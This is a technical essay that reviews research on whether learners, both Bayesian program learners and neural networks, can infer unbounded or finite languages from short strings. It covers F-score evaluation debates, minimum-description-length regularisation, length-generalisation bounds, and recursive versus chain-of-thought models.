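Each call to F0 returns either a single a or its input with one more a. The innermost call starts from the empty string and always returns a, so three calls produce at most aaa. The strings a and aa keep their probabilities of 1/3 and 2/9, and aaa gets the remaining 4/9.

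Not counting the coin's weight, this program has ten symbols and the recursive one has seven. Raising the limit by one takes one more call. For high limits, extra functions can double the number of calls. The first calls F0 twice, the second calls the first twice, and so on, so the number of extra symbols only needs to grow with log N.

An earlier draft from 2017 tests whether the learner can tell that a language is infinite. One sample came from all strings of a's and the other from strings of at most three a's. In both, each length was half as probable as the one before. The draft reports that a learner that prefers simplicity needs more data before it rules out strings of four or more a's.

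The two programs above give an estimate of how many strings the learner needs, if the coin is fair and each symbol takes four bits. The limited program is 12 bits longer. As with the machine that always stops after its tenth a, only strings of the greatest length, here aaa, are evidence for the limit, and each provides one bit. One string in seven is aaa, so the learner needs 84 strings on average to make up the difference. For a limit of four, the program is 16 bits longer and only one string in 15 has four a's, so the average rises to 240. Noise and other possible programs would change these figures somewhat.

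### Learning compared with memorising

Yang and Piantadosi score each program on its 25 most probable strings. Precision is the share of these that occur in the data from the target language. Recall is the share of the data's 25 most frequent strings that the program produces. A program that is too general has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. The F score combines the two and equals 1 only if both equal 1. Yang and Piantadosi average the scores over the best programs, weighted by posterior probability, and compare the result with the score of a learner that only memorises its sample.

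The program learner needed little data for most of the languages it learned, often fewer than ten strings. On the language of equal runs of a's, b's and c's, such as aabbcc, its F score was nearly perfect after about ten strings, while memorising took about 100,000 to reach a similar level. A memoriser must see a string to learn it, and with a stopping probability of 1/3, the 25th most probable string of such a language turns up only about once in 50,000 draws.

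No context-free grammar can generate that language, but the learner found a one-line program for it. Each time the program calls itself, it puts an a in front and a c behind, and passes on a longer string of b's for the middle. Some languages that need only a finite-state machine were harder to learn because they have no short program. Yang and Piantadosi conclude that description length predicts difficulty better than the type of grammar a language needs.

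Some patterns have no short program, even with operations that can express any computation. The learner had difficulty with strings that contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order. It learned only approximately the language of strings of a's whose length is a power of two (2, 4, 8 and so on), and it never learned the language in which a string is repeated as many times as it has symbols.

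The distribution of string lengths also affects learning. In experiments by Jun Lai and Fenna Poletiek, people learned nested strings such as aabb better when short examples were more common than long ones. In the 2017 draft, the model learned from samples of the same size, 144 strings, and also reached a higher F score sooner when short strings were more common. A recursive program that flips a coin to decide whether to recurse again produces fewer long strings than short ones, so it is a poor fit for a sample with equal numbers of each length.

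### Finite targets

Only two of the 56 simple patterns are finite: strings of one to three a's and strings of one to four a's. Both were harder for the learner than the infinite language of all strings of a's, as the simplicity argument predicts. Later, in *Reply to Kodner et al*, Piantadosi and Yang (2022) wrote that the model learns "everything from finite sets to context-sensitive grammars".

When a language has only a few strings, the F score shows whether the learner has found the length limit. If the target is a, aa and aaa, the recursive program has perfect recall, but only three of its 25 most probable strings belong to the target, so its precision is 12% and its F score is 0.21. To score 1, the learner has to shift its posterior to programs that generate nothing longer than aaa.

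Memorising works well here because, with the distribution in the 2017 draft, all three strings appear within about eight draws on average, long before the 84 needed in the example above. Yang and Piantadosi also found that their learner was no faster than memorising on two finite languages from experiments by James Morgan, Elissa Newport and a colleague.

The two target languages made up of strings of a's have limits of four or less, so the results do not show whether the learner could find a limit of ten or twenty. The learner had trouble with some other finite languages for a different reason. It had difficulty with one from a 1960s experiment by Martin Braine and only approximated a set of English auxiliary verb sequences, such as "has been eating". Yang and Piantadosi attribute the second result to the complexity of the language and the limits of their search.

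### The criticism by Kodner, Caplan and Yang

In July 2022, Kodner, Caplan and Charles Yang (not Yuan Yang) objected to the scoring method in *Another model not for the learning of language*. They argued that the test uses the training data and covers only the 25 most probable strings. A grammar could allow far too many rare sentences, or far too few, and still get a perfect score.

To make the point, they tested a trigram model, which predicts each symbol from the two before it and which linguists have long considered inadequate for human language. It did well on several of the languages from psychology experiments and beat the program learner on some. They add that after seven days the program learner had failed on a 35-sentence fragment of English covering auxiliary verbs.

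Piantadosi and Yang reply that the critics tried the trigram model only on finite-state languages, which such models can represent. On languages beyond finite-state machines, the same score correctly shows that the model fails. But trigram models cannot represent every finite-state language. They cannot represent the set a, aa and aaa, for example, because the last two symbols are the same after aa as after aaa. A trigram model that allows a third a must therefore allow a fourth, and so on without limit. Even models with a longer memory cannot represent Savitch's parity language, because no fixed number of recent symbols determines whether the total number of 1s is odd.

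The objection about training data is weaker for small samples. Ten strings cannot include all of the 25 most probable strings, so a learner that scores almost 1 after ten strings must have generalised to strings it has not seen. With 100,000 strings, a learner that only memorises its sample scores almost as well.

Kodner and colleagues also object that the score doesn't measure structure. "They are flying airplanes" has two meanings, and a learner that produces the right string may still assign it the wrong structure. Elliot Murphy and Evelina Leivada made a similar criticism. In *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, Piantadosi and Yang (2022) reply that a learner must find the right structure to get the set of strings right. That claim is too strong, because different programs can produce the same strings in different ways, as the original article acknowledges. The dispute does not affect whether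 a language is finite, which depends only on its strings.

### What 25 strings reveal about long ones

Suppose the target language allows any number of a's and a program generates at most 25. The program's 25 most probable strings are the same as the target's, so it has perfect precision and recall. The same is true if the target stops at 30 a's and the program has no limit. For strings of a's, an error in the limit can therefore lower the score only if the target or the program has a limit below 25.

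Yang and Piantadosi's software also misses improbable strings during learning. To work out which strings a program can produce, it follows only sequences of choices with a probability of at least about one in 3.3 million. For the program with a stopping probability of 1/3, it finds only strings of up to 35 a's. It would list the same strings with the same probabilities for a program with a limit of 40 a's, so the learner would choose the unlimited program because it is shorter.

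Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, point out that long enough strings never reach the top 25, and that the ranking requires assumptions about which strings are more probable. They instead test whether a learner correctly identifies which symbols can come next at each point in strings of up to length 40. For example, after 30 a's, the learner should allow either another a or the end of the string. This test would detect a program that stops at 30 a's but not one that stops at 50.

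A model can get a perfect score and still fail on longer strings. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that other researchers had trained to imitate this kind of learner. After 1,000 strings with equal runs of a's and b's, its F score was 1, but it put the end of the string in the wrong place whenever each run had more than 38 symbols.

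The score for English has the same weakness. Its target grammar allows adjectives, prepositional phrases and clauses with "that" to repeat without limit, and Yang and Piantadosi scored it on the 100 most probable strings instead of 25. They report an F score of 1.0 after a few hundred sentences, but after 200, programs with similar posterior probabilities still disagreed about rare strings absent from the sample. Kodner and colleagues contrast this with children, who arrive at very similar grammars.

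One can also read the program that a program learner produces. Yang and Piantadosi list the best programs for every language and judge that most compute the target correctly or come very close. In the one-line program for a's, the call to F0 can repeat forever, so we know the language is infinite without testing long strings. A more complicated program may be as hard to judge as the undecided six-state Turing machines.

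## Neural networks trained on short strings

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight, and training adjusts the weights to fit the data. These weights are much harder to read than a one-line program, so researchers usually test whether a network has learned an unlimited rule by giving it strings longer than any in its training sample.

Most of these tests use recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, carry numbers forward in memory, and give a probability for each possible next symbol. The usual test language consists of strings with n a's followed by n b's. After the first b, the rest of the string is predictable, so a network handles a given n correctly if it predicts the end after exactly n b's, and it has to count to do this for every n.

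To succeed on long strings, a network must be trained on a measure that scores the unlimited rule above competing rules, training must find that rule, and the network must be able to apply it to long inputs without losing count. A failure on long strings does not by itself show which of these conditions was not met.

### Starting weights that carry a preference for simple languages

A new network starts with random weights and only a weak preference for simple languages. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to train a stronger preference into the starting weights. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory stores. In each round, they drew a language from a prior that favours short descriptions, trained a copy of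 the network on some of the language's strings, and measured the copy's errors on others. They adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better.

After 25,000 rounds, McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on the 56 simple patterns from Yang and Piantadosi's study, none of which it had been trained on. With samples of 1 to 10,000 strings, its F scores came close to those of the program learner. A network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many strings as the program learner to reach the same score. The new network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the program learner took up to seven days. This speed let them train the network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. It then handled recursion in English better than a standard network did.

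These F scores can hide failures on long strings. Tarshish and colleagues (2026) trained one of the published networks on samples of different sizes, made up of strings with n a's followed by n b's, and checked every n up to 1,000.

| Training strings | Longest n in training | F score | Correct up to n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
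| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The starting weights help. After training on ten strings with at most four a's, the network placed the end correctly in strings more than ten times as long. Training on 10,000 times as much data did not extend this range. More data did help with strings made of equal runs of a's, b's and c's, where the highest correct run length rose from 21 to 82, but this is still far short of a rule that works at any length.

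Well and colleagues attribute the failure to the training objective, which is to minimise the bits needed to encode the sample, with no penalty for a complicated network. Any preference for simplicity therefore comes only from the network's initial weights. McCoy and Griffiths stopped after 6 passes through a sample of ten strings and 15 passes through a sample of 100. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the networks fitted the sample better but new strings worse. Performance fell only slightly on the two finite patterns, strings of up to three a's and strings of up to four, because the sample already contained most of the test strings.

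These experiments test whether training finds the unlimited rule, and this network does not learn it. Other researchers have proved that an LSTM can count, so the network's design is not the obstacle.

### Penalties on weights and penalties on description length

Engineers often add a penalty to stop a network from fitting accidental patterns in its sample. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. Both favour small weights, but a small weight need not be simple. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but it takes more digits to write as a fraction (1,117/50,000 rather than 1/10).

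Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compared these penalties with the network's description length, the number of bits needed to list its units, connections, and weights written as fractions. They used a search that changes networks at random and tends to keep the better ones. They included a network that already solved the task perfectly in the starting population to see whether the search would keep it.

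For equal runs of a's and b's, the training set had 500 strings, in which each a had a 70% chance of being followed by another. The test covered every run length up to 1,000 more than the longest in training. The last column below shows how many more bits the test strings take under the network's probabilities than under the true ones.

| Penalty | Network, bits | Training data, bits | Sum | Excess on test |
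|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct network before the search | 139 | 1,532 | 1,671 | 0% |
| Description length | 139 | 1,529 | 1,668 | 0.1% |
| L1 | 460 | 1,498 | 1,958 | 0.2% |
| L2 | 600 | 1,515 | 2,115 | 11.4% |
| None, apart from a cap on size | 430 | 1,488 | 1,918 | 13.0% |

Without a penalty, the search replaced the correct network with one that encodes the data in 44 fewer bits but takes 291 more bits to describe. The networks chosen with L1, L2 or no penalty also gave probability zero to at least one correct symbol in the test. This had not happened in training, so each network excluded at least one string that was not in its training data. The L1 network's test score is still nearly perfect because the test weights strings by their probability, and long strings are very improbable.

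A learner that minimizes description length has no reason to add a limit here. In a similar sample of 500 strings, the longest run had 22 a's. A limit of 22 would save about 0.3 bits over the whole sample, but encoding the number 22 as a weight takes eleven bits, and any connections that use it would add to that.

Because the correct network was included from the start, the experiment tests which network scores best on each measure. It doesn't show whether a search could find the correct one by itself, or how description length would work with gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. Description length changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimize it, and Abudy and colleagues could run gradient descent only with the other penalties. Starting from correct weights, it made the test score slightly worse each time, by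 at most half a percent for this language. Their own search needed 252 processor cores for up to two days, while gradient descent took under an hour on a personal computer.

They also tested five other languages, but only the test with equal runs of a's, b's and c's went far beyond the training lengths. For nested brackets, the training strings had up to 200 symbols and the test strings at most ten. For a small fragment of English, the description-length search replaced the correct 870-bit network with a 414-bit one that gave probability zero to a correct word. A preference for short descriptions can therefore also produce a network that excludes valid sentences. But the 870-bit network was built by hand and was larger than necessary, so a correct network with a better score may exist.

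### Searches that began without the answer

These experiments grew out of earlier work that started the search from random networks instead of a correct one. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) evolved 125,000 random networks for 25,000 generations and scored them by total description length. For strings of n a's followed by n b's, one search used a sample of 100 strings with n up to 14, and another used 500 strings with n up to 22. Both searches found a network that correctly predicted where the string ends for all of the next 1,001 values of n.

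The network from the larger sample is small enough to understand by inspection. One unit adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and the string ends when the count returns to zero. Lan and colleagues proved that, if the arithmetic is exact, the network's probabilities are correct for every n, with an error below one in a million. The search had therefore found the unlimited rule.

For comparison, they trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, with L1, L2 or no penalty. The best network predicted 99.8% of the predictable symbols correctly. But a network that always predicted another b and never ended the string would also score about 99.8%, because it would make only one mistake per string.

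The search by description length failed on strings with two kinds of nested brackets. Lan and colleagues built a correct network by hand with a total description length of 147,804 bits, but the search stopped at a worse network with 148,497 bits. Because the correct network had the shorter description, this failure came from the search rather than the measure.

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) then asked why ordinary training fails even when the network can represent the rule. They built an LSTM by hand that is correct for every n, and trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one, trained on runs of up to 21 a's, was correct up to n = 72, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. They had chosen it using additional strings with n from 22 to 71, so it stayed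 correct for only one value of n beyond those they had used to select it.

The trained network loses a little of its count at each step. The hand-built network avoids this with weights as large as 254, which hold its gates fully open or shut. Penalties on weight size therefore penalize the weights that keep the count accurate. At the mildest L1 setting, the hand-built network scores about 250 and the trained one about 17, where lower is better. The hand-built network does better on description length, at about 3,900 against 5,900, because its weights, such as 127 and 254, are short numbers to write, while the trained weights are long fractions.

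Lan and colleagues also varied the weights around the hand-built network. With L1 or L2, a nearby network scored better than the hand-built one but handled long strings worse, while with description length, none they tried scored better. This supports the view that the unlimited rule is the best hypothesis by that measure, although they could explore only a small part of the possible weights.

### How long the labelled strings have to be

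The simplest hypothesis that fits short strings can still be wrong about longer ones. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) consider a learner that receives the label of every binary string up to some length and picks the simplest hypothesis that fits. They worked out how large that length must be to rule out such errors.

The labelled strings must be long enough to separate any two hypotheses that are no more complex than the target. If two of these hypotheses agree on all the labelled strings, any learner will be wrong about one of them. If no two agree, every other hypothesis that fits the strings is more complex than the target, so a learner that prefers simpler hypotheses picks the target. No other learner can guarantee success with shorter strings.

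For a finite-state machine with n states, labels up to length 2n − 2 are enough. The count here includes a state for rejected strings, so that every state has a move for every symbol. The proof for two or more states shows how to rebuild the smallest machine for the language:

1. Some string of at most n − 1 symbols leads to each state, so strings of up to n symbols cover every move.
2. Accepting and rejecting states form two groups. Looking one symbol further ahead must split at least one group, unless every state is already alone. If nothing split, the states within a group would behave identically forever and a smaller machine would do. Going from two groups to n therefore takes at most n − 2 symbols.
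3. Labels up to length n + (n − 2) = 2n − 2 therefore reveal every state and every move.

These labels determine the machine, so any two different languages with machines of at most n states differ on at least one label. The simplest hypothesis that fits all the labels must therefore be correct.

The bound is much higher for a language with a length limit than for one without. Savitch's parity language without a limit needs two states, so labels for the seven strings up to length two, including the empty string, are enough. With a limit of N symbols, the machine needs 2N states plus one for rejected strings, and the bound rises to 4N. For a limit of ten, this means labelling all strings up to length 40, which is more than two trillion strings.

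The language of strings of one to ten a's is an example of what happens when the labeled strings are too short. Its alphabet has one symbol, so each length has one label. Its machine has 12 states, and the length bound is 22.

| Labels up to length | Simplest machine that fits | States |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One or more a's | 2 |
| 11 | Any number of a's not divisible by 11 | 11 |
| 12 | Tie between one to ten a's and a loop of 12 states | 12 |
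| 13 or more | One to ten a's | 12 |

After the first rejected string, the learner switches from one infinite language to another. It settles on the finite language at length 13, well before length 22, where it is guaranteed to be right, but it cannot know that it is right. Some language with a longer string always fits the same labels, so a learner that must consider every finite language can never safely announce that it has finished, as Chen and colleagues note. A learner that knows the machine has at most 12 states can stop at length 22.

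For context-free grammars, no program can compute such a bound from the size of the grammar. If one could, comparing two grammars on every string up to the bound would decide whether they specify the same language. Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that no procedure can decide this, even for grammars whose rules have at most one nonterminal on the right. A sufficient length exists for each size, because there are only finitely many grammars of that size, but it grows so fast that no computable function stays above it. A short wrong grammar can therefore agree with the right one on every string up to an enormous length.

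Chen and colleagues also found bounds for some simple counting programs related to transformers, the networks behind most current language models. The simplest of these programs accepts a string of length n if

```
a × (number of 1s) − b × n − d > 0
```

If the whole numbers a, b and d have absolute values of at most T, labels for strings of length up to 3T² are enough. Some of these programs specify finite languages. With a = 1, b = 2 and d = −10, a string is accepted only if its length plus its number of 0s is below ten, so the longest accepted string has nine symbols. Programs with two layers of counting need labels for far longer strings.

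All these results concern which hypothesis is simplest, for a learner with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the simplest hypothesis is impractical in general, so their bounds do not predict whether a trained network will find it.

### When a shortcut is shorter than the rule

Very short strings can favour a finite language. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of n 0s followed by n 1s, with labels for every string of up to four symbols. Of these strings, only 01 and 0011 belong to the language. A rule that lists these two strings fits all the labels and can be shorter than a rule that compares the lengths of the two runs, but it rejects every longer string in the language.

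Their simplicity learner chooses

```
the shortest rule that gives the right answer for every training input
```

This is the simplicity prior without a likelihood, since a rule either fits all the answers or is rejected. If the training inputs are random draws, the chosen rule will probably do well on further draws from the same source. If the correct rule takes 1,000 bits and the learner sees 100,000 examples, the chosen rule's error rate is at most 0.7% with 95% confidence. Even with this guarantee, the learner could be wrong about every long input if long inputs are rare.

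Yang and colleagues apply this to language models that solve problems in steps. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes all its steps into one text and reads the whole text before adding each symbol. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem, solves it there, and returns only the answer.

Their main theorem concerns subproblems whose answers depend only on their own text. Suppose a rule that uses the whole input fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the subproblem's text. Then for at least one training example, the shorter rule gives the right answer in context but a different answer when it is given the subproblem alone. Otherwise it would also fit the data using only the subproblem's text, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer. The theorem doesn't show how often such a shortcut is simpler than the intended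 rule in practice.

Yang and colleagues trained two copies of a six-layer transformer to evaluate nested expressions whose answers were digits. One copy learned from complete texts and the other from separate ones. The complete training texts were at most 595 symbols long.

| Length compared with the training maximum | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
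| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On the longest problems, chain of thought does no better than guessing one of ten digits. A model could score this low because it learned the wrong rule, or because it learned the right rule but misapplied it in a long text. To find out which, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, the answer to a deeply nested subproblem always matched the final answer during training. When the two no longer matched, the chain-of-thought model was right only 7% of the time and gave the subproblem's answer in 93% of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to that answer, was right 87% of the time. In another experiment, the final answer depended during training on whether it appeared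 at an odd or even position in the text. When this pattern no longer held, the chain-of-thought model still followed it in 90% of cases.

Training found the wrong rule in these experiments, although the right one was available in principle. Yang and colleagues also prove that an idealised transformer reading the complete text can imitate the recursive model with only a few extra layers.

The recursive model largely avoids long inputs by splitting a long problem into short texts. Its accuracy falls to 76% only on the longest problems, where some of these texts are longer than any in training. For those texts, the experiment does not show whether the model learned a rule with a length limit, or learned a rule without one and failed to carry it out.
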